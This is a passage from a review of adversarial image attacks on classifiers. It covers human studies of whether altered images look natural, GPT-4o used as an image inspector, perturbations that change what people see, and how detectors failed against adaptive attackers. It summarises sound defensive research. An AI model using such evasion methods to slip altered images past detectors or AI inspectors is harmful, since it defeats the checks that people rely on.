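| Difference in rating | Standard error | Ordinary test | Distance from top of margin, in standard errors | Equivalence shown? |
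|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | No significant difference | 1.0 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | No significant difference | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | Significant difference | 3.3 | Yes |

The first two studies found the same difference, but only the second was precise enough to rule out a large one. In the third, people rated the altered images lower, but by an amount the researcher had decided in advance was too small to matter.

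### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues built their SCOOTER study around such a test. They examined six unrestricted attacks, which make changes meant to look natural, with no limit on pixel distance. Three of the attacks alter colour. SemAdv shifts hue and saturation, cAdv recolours regions with a colouring network, and NCF gives each region colours drawn from a realistic distribution. The other three, DA, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

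For each attack, the researchers recruited a separate group of 50 to 74 people online, 346 in total. Recruits first had to pass a colour-vision test and then identify the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited those pairs by hand to avoid training people on any particular attack. In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, chosen at random, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers used six more images to check whether people were paying attention, and excluded anyone who failed two or more. In the SemAdv experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited remained at the end. The six groups produced 34,600 ratings.

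Participants had no time limit and spent an average of 6 to 8 seconds on each image. The researchers also encouraged close inspection by advertising the study as "How good are you at detecting modified images?", explaining the common signs of editing and offering a place on a leaderboard for accurate ratings.

The researchers set the margin at 0.2 points. Before the equivalence test, they fitted a statistical model that allowed for the random assignment of images to participants. All six attacks failed:

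| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DA | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The study shows a real difference for each attack. A failed equivalence test alone wouldn't prove that two groups differ, since a study that is too small will also fail. But the p-value for a gap smaller than 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack. The p-values of two opposite one-sided tests add up to 1, so the test for a gap larger than 0.2 would have given a p-value below 0.001.

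People also rated the real photographs lower when the attack was subtle. In four of the groups, real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03, but the AdvPP and ACA groups gave them average ratings of 0.59 and 0.72 and spent about 2 seconds longer on each image. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that these raters had to examine every picture more carefully. In the M-Attack-V2 study, the false-alarm rate also rose from 2% to 6.9% when the perturbations became fainter. A false-alarm rate from one study therefore can't serve as the baseline for another, even if both use similar photographs.

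Newer or more complex attacks did not always do better. SemAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than three newer ones. Fazlija and colleagues also conclude that success against the classifier does not correlate with how real the images look. Six attacks are too few to establish that, and there may be a trade-off in the table's results. The attack with the smallest gap fooled the classifier with 8.1% of its images, while the one with the largest gap did so with 92.2%. The rank correlation between success and gap across all six is 0.71, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with so few attacks.

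### Image-quality metrics ranked the attacks almost backwards

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the attacks with eight standard measures of image quality. For each measure, the best attack received 5 points and the worst 0. NCF, which people found the least convincing, came first with 31 points out of 40. SemAdv and DA had 21 each, and cAdv had 19. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human ratings, came last with 17 and 11. The rank correlation between the points and the human results is about −0.75.

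Differences in sample size, rather than perception, may explain part of this reversal. Several of the eight measures compare whole sets of images, and because the researchers could use only successful attacks, NCF supplied about 2,700 images and AdvPP only about 240. One of these measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger when estimated from fewer images, so an attack that rarely succeeded would have scored badly on it even if its images had been perfect. The distance was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP.

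The researchers tested 15 scores that compare an altered image with its original, and checked how well each one predicted people's ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, agreed with people most consistently, but its correlation with their ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. The measured difference between an image and its original was therefore a poor guide to whether a viewer without the original would suspect the image.

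### Limits of the SCOOTER results

The most serious limit is that all six attacks had to fool a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 4 levels per pixel value. Fazlija and colleagues chose this classifier to make the test more demanding, and acknowledge that it may explain why their images looked more heavily altered than the samples in the original papers. They also suggest that those papers may have picked flattering samples.

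They also checked whether images that look more convincing to people fool more or fewer of four ordinary classifiers, and found almost no relationship. They infer from this that the result doesn't depend on their choice of target. But the check doesn't really answer the objection, because its images still came from attacks on the hardened classifier. It can't show how good the images would look if the attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier from the start. The study is strong evidence that these six attacks become conspicuous when the classifier resists them, but weaker evidence about the images in the papers that introduced the attacks.

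SCOOTER's test also covers more than attacks. Its instructions told participants to rate an image as modified if it had a social-media filter, unusual colouring or unnaturally sharp edges, or was simply in greyscale. A greyscale holiday photograph would therefore count as modified, but it is benign in the sense that matters here because nobody altered it to mislead a model. A moderator on a photo-sharing site sees filtered pictures all day and would have no reason to suspect one more. An image can therefore fail SCOOTER's test and still pass inspection where ordinary editing is common, though the same reasoning would not apply at a passport office.

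The 0.2 margin has a weakness, though none of these attacks came close enough to the margin to expose it. Fazlija and colleagues derived it by drawing 50 million random subsets of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the experiment with the widest spread, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The margin therefore reflects random variation between groups of raters, not how much suspicion an attacker could tolerate. Because the test uses averages, an attack could stay at the edge of the margin even if the ratings of 5% of its images fell from "definitely real" to "definitely modified", as long as the rest matched the real photographs. Researchers whose attack passes the test should therefore also have to report its worst-rated images.

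Participants also used their own desktop screens, had a median age of 29 and included a disproportionate number of South African citizens. These limitations matter less because they could not plausibly explain gaps of one to three points on a five-point scale.

### AI models as stand-in inspectors

Tests on people are slow and cost money, so researchers have tried using AI models to rate images instead. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for the human participants and had it rate each image separately on the same scale. At about 0.17 US cents per image, rating a full set of 2,966 altered images would cost $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack.

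| Attack | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified | Its mean rating | People's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| DA | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |

This ranked attacks far better than the image-quality metrics did. The detection rates fall in the same order as the gaps in the human ratings, except that DA and SemAdv are swapped. But GPT-4o judged the best attack, AdvPP, poorly. It rated the average AdvPP image as closer to real than modified, whereas people rated it as closer to modified.

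If we count the 4.2% of real photographs that GPT-4o didn't rate as real as false alarms, its d′ for AdvPP is about 1.2. GPT-4o could therefore tell AdvPP images from real ones to some extent, but it was biased towards rating pictures as real. A lower cut-off might have caught more of the AdvPP images, but with more false alarms.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* showed its one hazy satellite picture to a set of models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models. The models cast 19 votes for manipulated and 18 for natural. The paper describes people's judgement as stronger, with 21 of 30 votes for manipulated, but a difference that large between such small groups would arise by chance about one time in eight. The models judged no clean picture either, so their near-even split could mean that the haze was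 ambiguous or that they were guessing.

Unlike a person, a model used as a stand-in inspector is a neural network, so it may also be vulnerable to the attack it is supposed to judge. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) measured how perturbations change vision-language models' verdicts on whether an image is authentic. Two of the models, both based on an older design called BLIP, struggled with this task even on unperturbed images. A verdict of "real" from a model might therefore mean that the image looks natural, that the model is bad at the task, or that the perturbation has fooled the model as well as the classifier.

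People gave low ratings to every attack that GPT-4o mostly flagged, so a researcher whose images fail a stand-in model's check can probably skip the human study and go back to improving the attack. But an attack that passes the check still needs to be tested on people, because they were suspicious of AdvPP even though GPT-4o did not flag most of its images.

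## When a perturbation changes what people see in the image

An alteration can change how people label an image without making them suspicious. If an attack turns a blurry horse into a convincing deer, someone who sees only the new picture may suspect nothing and call it a deer. So testing whether people notice an alteration doesn't show whether they would still give the image its original label.

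A standard robustness test counts a classifier as wrong whenever it assigns an image within the budget a different label from the original. This is fair only if people would keep the original label for every such image. Sharif and colleagues' experiments show that people do not always do so for changes of about 25 levels. The evidence on smaller changes is more mixed and depends heavily on which network the attacker uses to design the perturbation.

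### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people with perturbations designed to fool ten networks at once. The researchers added a first layer to the networks that blurred each image roughly as the eye does away from the point of gaze. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by frames of random noise that limited further processing.

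The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, so people could see them, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the object. Because any noise this strong might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, the researchers also showed photographs with the perturbation flipped top to bottom, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. The difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and participant numbers, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage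 points for the rise in the error rate.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", by up to 40 levels, and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the class the image had been altered towards more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. Poor image quality can't easily explain this, because degrading a picture of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

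The researchers asked whether they had fooled people or changed the true class of the image. They concluded that they had fooled people, because viewers with no time limit still gave the original label. They added that this reasoning wouldn't work for an attack on people with unlimited time, because judging such an attack would require a better standard of truth than what people see.

### Small biases with unlimited time

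Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Each of their three main experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which version looked more like a cat and others which looked more like a truck, so participants who always chose the sharper version would have scored no better than chance.

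At 2 levels, 52% of participants' choices followed the perturbation. After correcting for chance matches, this means the perturbation swayed participants in only about 4% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to design the perturbations followed them in 85.3% of choices, or about 71% after the same correction.

The effect on people is tiny, but it means the two versions were not strictly indistinguishable. (They could differ from each other by up to 4 levels, because each could move 2 levels in opposite directions.) The perturbations influenced a forced choice without changing what most people thought the photograph showed. People made relatively few errors when labeling single images, even at 16 levels.

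Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between them fell to near chance once its experiments controlled for factors such as the selection of images and the available answers. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Asking two questions about the same pair of images rules out a general preference for one of them, but people might still choose an altered picture of an omelette as more cat-like because it is slightly greyer.

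### Perturbations from networks trained to resist attack

Perturbations have much larger effects when the attacker designs them with a hardened network, one trained to resist attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary network with three hardened versions of the same design. In their tests, 119 people recruited online saw altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories such as dog, frog and insect.

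At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from one of the hardened networks led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of their answers. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same L2 size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. The results hardly changed across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on a very brief glimpse.

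The size of the perturbation can't explain the difference, because the budgets and the starting photographs were the same. As Veerabadran and colleagues note, one proposed explanation of adversarial examples is that networks use features that predict the label without causing it, and that people may be much less sensitive to these features.

Suppose 1,000 scattered pixel values are each 1 level brighter in cat photographs than in dog photographs, and one large patch is 40 levels brighter. A classifier could use either difference. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can make all 1,000 values in a cat photograph darker than in a typical dog photograph, but the patch will still be 32 levels brighter. If training includes these altered images with the label "cat", the classifier learns to rely on the patch.

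A typical cat is then safe, because the attacker would have to darken the patch by more than 20 levels to push it past the midpoint between the two animals. The attack still works on cats whose patch was already close to that midpoint. If people also rely on the patch, small changes to these images are the most likely to affect them too. So a hardened network's remaining errors should include more images that people also find confusing.

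Attacks that search for the smallest successful change also need larger, more visible changes against a hardened network. Whether adversarial images look benign therefore depends on the model under attack. Fazlija and colleagues' study used a hardened model.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that differ from an original but produce much the same response in a network. People classified the images generated from a hardened network more accurately than those generated from an ordinary one.

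But more hardening doesn't always bring a network closer to human vision. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, perturbations from networks trained against an L2 budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than same-sized perturbations from networks trained against a budget of 3. Perturbations also typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a hardened network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that networks hardened against changes of 4 levels can still have category boundaries that differ substantially from people's.

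### CIFAR-10 images that people also misread

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether this affects a standard benchmark. They trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, then a record, under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8 levels. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

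| Attacked test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Network kept the original label | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, image deceptive (most people made the same mistake as the network) | about 280 |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous (no clear object) | about 440 |

The network made 727 of its errors (28%) on images that no longer clearly showed the labelled object. People would average 90.46% accuracy over the whole test if they correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. This is an upper estimate, because nobody checked those images. The researchers had separately predicted, from how accuracy grew with network size and training data, that networks would also level off at about 90%.

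Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the 727 attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so any images that were hard to read before the attack can't explain most of the effect. But they labelled the unaltered versions second, so practice may have widened the gap. A more serious weakness is that all three people were members of the research team.

### What this does to robustness scores

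If a perturbation makes a horse look like a deer to people, and the network also labels it a deer, the benchmark still counts the network's answer as wrong. A network that always agreed with people therefore could not score 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these invalid images, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

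That correction favours the network used to make the list, because it got every removed image wrong and removing them could only raise its score. An attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently and might leave some of them readable. For a fair comparison, people would need to check the attacked images separately for each network.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, also argues that researchers should reconsider how they measure robustness. He found that attacks of up to 8 levels on his own defence often changed what people saw, but his published evidence for this is thin. He showed a lecture audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the network's wrong labels, which were "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Fort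 was defending his method against a paper that claimed to have broken it, but he did show that a programming error had let that paper's perturbations reach as much as 160 levels.

The 8-level budget is still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 27% to 64% at that budget for a selection of hardened CIFAR-10 networks. Invalid images may matter less for the weaker networks, because attacks can fool them without changing what people see in the image. If so, the scoring problem gets worse as networks improve.

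Some recent tests do check whether the altered image keeps its label. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about text and images, reports attack success with and without requiring the altered image to pass a label check. For common image perturbations, requiring the check lowered the success rate on every dataset and for every model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had people label photographs partly covered by geometric patterns, with no time limit. Their answers were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level, which confirms that those images kept their labels.

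### When the label changes and the model's answer doesn't

A perturbation may turn an image of a horse into one of a deer while the network still outputs "horse". The benchmark will count this as a success, so checking only the network's recorded failures misses the error. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases, called invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a perturbation within the budget changes the label people give the image but not the label the classifier gives it.

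The researchers started from MNIST digits. For each one, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the budget. A member of the team also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit:

| Budget | Automatic attack | Edited by hand |
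|---|---|---|
| L0 (successful images changed 26 of 784 pixels on average) | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity of 0.3 (about 77 levels) | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity of 0.4 (102 levels) | 37% | 88% |

These changes are easy to see, so they aren't evidence about invisibility, but researchers had used the same budgets to measure robustness on MNIST. One defence came with a proof that the network labelled at least 87% of test digits correctly and that no change of up to 0.4 could alter those labels. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it covers some images that no longer show the original digit.

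No single perturbation budget avoids both kinds of error. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class. A network trained against changes smaller than ε* may still fail on larger changes that leave the label the same, such as a slight shift of the whole image. If the network is instead made to ignore all changes up to some size above ε*, it will misclassify the image that people now see differently. A better distance measure could in principle solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, because anyone with such a measure could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

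The tests also show that hardening can make this error more common. On the images that people relabelled at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five hardened networks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because MNIST's tidy, centred digits include few in-between shapes. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

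A related attack makes the image unreadable instead of changing its class. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images while keeping the network's answer correct. A second network, used as a rough substitute for human viewers, fell to 48.5% accuracy on these images while the first stayed at 100%. Borji's test on real people had only five participants.

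### Does low resolution explain the effect?

A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so an animal's head may cover just a few dozen of them. Perhaps people misread the attacked images because the originals were barely recognizable, and the same attack would not change what people see in an ordinary photograph.

People misread Gaziv and colleagues' perturbed photographs even though these had 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so a perturbation can change the label people choose even when the resolution isn't low. But the perturbations could also be larger, because an L2 budget of 30 on a photograph of that size allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels per value, two and a half times the 8-level limit on CIFAR-10.

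Their results at smaller budgets are more comparable. With perturbations from the most effective hardened network, people chose the attacker's category in more than 10% of answers once the L2 budget reached about 9. That is a root-mean-square change of about 6 levels, although an L2 budget lets the attacker change some values by much more than 8. So larger photographs still show some effect at a similar average change, but it is far weaker than at a budget of 30.

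The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet is also only 4 levels. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change within that budget has an L2 length of at most 6.1, which is less than the budget of 9. Label changes are therefore probably rarer in the ImageNet benchmark than in the CIFAR-10 one. Veerabadran and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that people mislabelled few images of 256 by 256 pixels, even at 16 levels, but their perturbations apparently came from ordinary networks.

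The objection is partly right, because the 28% figure from CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger photographs. But perturbations can still change the label people give a high-resolution image. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that further study is needed to determine the extent of the problem in other benchmarks. A direct test would be to attack a strongly hardened ImageNet network at 4 and 8 levels, then ask people to label the attacked photographs and the originals with no time limit.

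## What image-statistics detectors measure and how they have performed

Contrary to the fourth premise, software may be able to reliably detect adversarial images that pass human inspection, because it has information that an inspector lacks. It can read the exact value of every pixel, run the classifier on an image, and record how each layer of the network responds. An image-statistics detector computes a score from some of this information and flags the image if the score is unusual for a benign one.

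Papers from 2016 and 2017 reported high detection rates with several kinds of score, but often against simple attacks by attackers who did not know about the detector. Attacks are much harder to detect when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know about the detector and take it into account.

### Principal components of the pixels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. In photographs, the early components are broad patterns such as overall brightness, and the late ones are fine patterns that vary little between images. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) applied PCA to CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, so there are 3,072 components. The first few components accounted for most of the variance.

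Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on the late components. A perturbation need not follow the patterns of ordinary photographs, so some of it should fall on components that benign images barely use. They divided each component by its standard deviation in benign images to make these small changes easier to detect. Suppose an early component has a standard deviation of 1,000 and a late one 0.5. A perturbation that adds 4 to both moves the early component by 0.004 standard deviations and the late one by 8.

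Their score was the variance of the late components after this division. It was often larger for images altered by the fast gradient sign method and by iterative attacks than for unaltered images. They reported reliable detection on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Noise residuals and frequency spectra

Another family of detectors comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. A sender can hide a message by shifting many pixel values by one level, a change nobody can see. To find such changes, steganalysis software predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction error, called the noise residual. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so this removes most of the picture and leaves most of the noise.

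Suppose a smooth row of pixels has levels 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. If each pixel is predicted as the average of its two neighbours, the three middle residuals are all 0. Adding the perturbation +2, −2, +2, −2, +2 changes the row to 102, 99, 104, 101, 106 and the residuals to −4, +4 and −4, twice the size of the change to each pixel. Brightening the whole row by 4 levels instead would leave the residuals at 0.

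Added noise is harder to detect in a photograph of gravel. If the photograph's residuals have a root-mean-square size of 30 levels, unrelated noise of 4 levels raises this to about 30.3, which an unaltered photograph of gravel could also have. Like a guard at a checkpoint, the detector has no original to compare with, so texture can hide a change from both.

A frequency spectrum measures how strong an image's patterns are at each scale, from broad shading (low frequencies) to pixel-sized grain (high frequencies). Photographs have strong low frequencies and weak high ones, so even a little extra grain can stand out. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compared 200 CIFAR-10 images before and after several attacks and found all the attacks mostly changed the middle and high frequencies.

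That finding depends partly on the measure, which divides each change by the frequency's original strength. Adding 2 to a low frequency of strength 1,000 changes it by 0.2%, while adding 2 to a high frequency of strength 4 changes it by 50%. A perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would therefore also seem to change the high ones more. This doesn't matter much for detection, which can use anything unusual for a photograph. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), a paper on removing perturbations, also uses percentage changes for the strength of each frequency, but it uses plain differences for phase, the position of each pattern's light and dark bands.

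Attacks don't have to leave a high-frequency trace. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) treats the success of low-frequency perturbations as established and tries to explain it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses an image-generating network to produce perturbations. On 100 images, these were much more concentrated at the lowest frequencies than perturbations from attacks that alter pixels directly.

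An attacker who moves a perturbation out of the high frequencies would probably evade a detector that checks only for excess grain, but the perturbation may be easier for people to notice because human vision is most sensitive to fairly coarse patterns.

### Responses inside the network

A detector can also use the classifier's internal responses. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, ran PCA on the responses of one late layer of an ImageNet classifier, using 50,000 ordinary photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones. The first two components didn't separate the groups at all. But on the last 1,000 to 1,500 components, the adversarial images varied much more than the ordinary ones, and some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average.

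A detector based on these late components was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it because the components contribute almost nothing to the classifier's decision. An attacker who knew of the detector could erase the traces there and still cause a misclassification.

Li and Li used the network's filters, each of which scans the image for a particular small pattern and returns a grid of responses. For every filter, they recorded the smallest and largest responses, the quartiles and a summary of the principal components. The detector works through the layers in order, clearing the images that look safely benign at each one and passing the rest on. In their early experiments, the first layer alone cleared more than 80% of benign images without clearing any adversarial ones. Li and Li also expected these statistics to resist attack because they don't give an attacker a usable gradient.

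Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the last hidden layer, where images of the same class should lie close together. Their detector asks whether an image that the classifier calls a cat lies near the training images of cats:

density(x) = average over training images s of exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²)

Here f(x) is the list of responses in that layer, s runs over the training images with the label that the classifier gave x, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes 0.0001. The detector flags images with a low density, which are far from all the training images with their assigned label.

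Their other score measures uncertainty. The detector runs the classifier many times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the classifier's units on each run. The answers should be much the same for a benign image but may vary for an adversarial one. Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores and counted images with random noise as benign, so that the detector couldn't succeed just by finding noise. In some cases it ranked an adversarial image as more suspicious than a benign one about 90% of the time or more.

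### Testing a whole set of images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested sets of images instead of single ones. They argued that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training images, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. A two-sample test should then detect the difference. It measures the distance between two sets of images and estimates how often a distance that large would arise if both sets came from the same distribution.

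An attack counted as "confidently detected" at a given set size if all 200 repetitions of the test found a difference. On MNIST, 50 images were enough to detect the fast gradient sign method, and 100 were enough for an attack that changed about 16 pixels. 500 images weren't enough to detect an attack that changed one pixel on average.

The fast gradient images used ε = 0.275, or about 70 levels out of 255. Anybody would see a change that large, so this success isn't evidence that the method can detect images that pass human inspection. The statistic also rises for changes that aren't attacks. It was 0.105 between ordinary training and test digits, 0.281 after a fast gradient attack with ε = 0.07, and 0.306 after mirroring the digits.

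A set-based test also can't identify which images are altered, and it works best when every image in the set is altered. If one image in 1,000 is altered, 95% of random batches of 50 contain none. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a detector for single images by giving the classifier an extra output class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it detected more than 99.7% of fast gradient images and about 84% of those from the attack that changes few pixels, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. They acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks can defeat their approach.

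### Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack

The work behind that footnote, by Carlini and Wagner, changed how researchers judge detectors. They tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including those of Hendrycks and Gimpel, Li and Li, Grosse and colleagues, and Feinman and colleagues. They started with an attacker who knew nothing about the detector but used Carlini and Wagner's own attack. This attack minimises the change to the image, so it leaves much less for a detector to find than the fast gradient sign method does.

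One of the ten, by Metzen and colleagues, was a second neural network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. It detected 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% and also flagged 28% of benign images. They found this detector very difficult to train, and its inventors might have done better. But Carlini and Wagner also reached 99% on the simple attacks with the same design, so errors in how they rebuilt it probably don't explain the whole drop.

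The two-sample test did worse. It detected no significant difference between ordinary and adversarial images, either in sets of 100 MNIST digits or in sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the entire test set. A version that compared the images differently might succeed, but a test that requires more than 10,000 adversarial images is no use to a defender.

Feinman and colleagues' density score failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than their originals and so looked more typical. This may be because many ordinary photographs are odd examples of their class. A dog photographed from behind, for example, may lie far from other dog images, and an attack that pushes it towards "cat" may put it among the ordinary cats. Flagging unusually typical images instead wouldn't obviously help, because the 80% figure compares each image with its own original, which a detector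 doesn't have.

Li and Li had designed their filter statistics to resist attackers who knew about the detector, but the stronger attack evaded it without being tailored to it. At the first layer, the detector caught 62% of adversarial MNIST digits and wrongly flagged 37% of benign ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 40% of benign ones. With all the layers combined, it wrongly flagged 92% of benign MNIST digits and 98% of benign CIFAR-10 images. Li and Li had used ImageNet, so these figures don't directly contradict theirs.

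Unlike some other detectors, the dropout score still worked at this stage. It caught 95% of the strong attack's CIFAR-10 images, although that attack typically changes pixel values by less than one level on average. Those images would probably pass human inspection, and if so, the fourth premise is false for attackers who don't know about the detector. The false-alarm rate for the 95% result isn't stated, though on MNIST the same score had caught 96% of images from simple attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

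### The border pixels of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector seemed at first to work when Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on MNIST. Ordinary and adversarial digits looked alike on the early principal components and very different on the late ones, as the original paper had reported. Carlini and Wagner then examined what those late components represented.

They were concentrated on the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in ordinary digits but slightly positive after a typical attack. According to Carlini and Wagner, a digit occupies 24 by 24 of the 28 by 28 pixels, so about 208 of the 784 pixels form this border. Pixels that never vary end up in the last principal components, and the final 74 components together held less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set.

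The normal spread is practically zero, so even a tiny positive value is enormous by comparison. The detector was therefore indirectly checking whether the margin of the picture was blank.

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame and have no blank margin. On them, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference in the principal components between ordinary and adversarial images. This shows that the signal came from the dataset and the attack, not from anything that all adversarial images share. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own CIFAR-10 results may still be accurate, because they used cruder attacks that may have left more noise.

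### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner then tested adaptive attackers, who optimised the image against the detector as well as the classifier. All ten methods failed. The remaining question was how much more distortion the attacker needed, and usually the answer was very little:

| Detector | Images | Strong attack, attacker unaware | Mean L2 without detector | Mean L2 when evading it |
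|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the pixels | MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of features | MNIST | caught, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

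A detector's success against an unaware attacker predicted almost nothing about its success against an attacker who knew about it. The extra-class detector caught 98.5% of the strong attack's digits, but an attacker could evade it every time with only 10% more distortion. The dropout detector caught fewer digits, but evading it required far more distortion. It was the only method that Carlini and Wagner didn't regard as completely broken, although their attack still beat it 98% of the time.

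Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. An attacker with 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, evaded the density detector with no extra distortion. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the images built on one network also fooled another trained on different pictures, and 15% more distortion raised the share to 98%.

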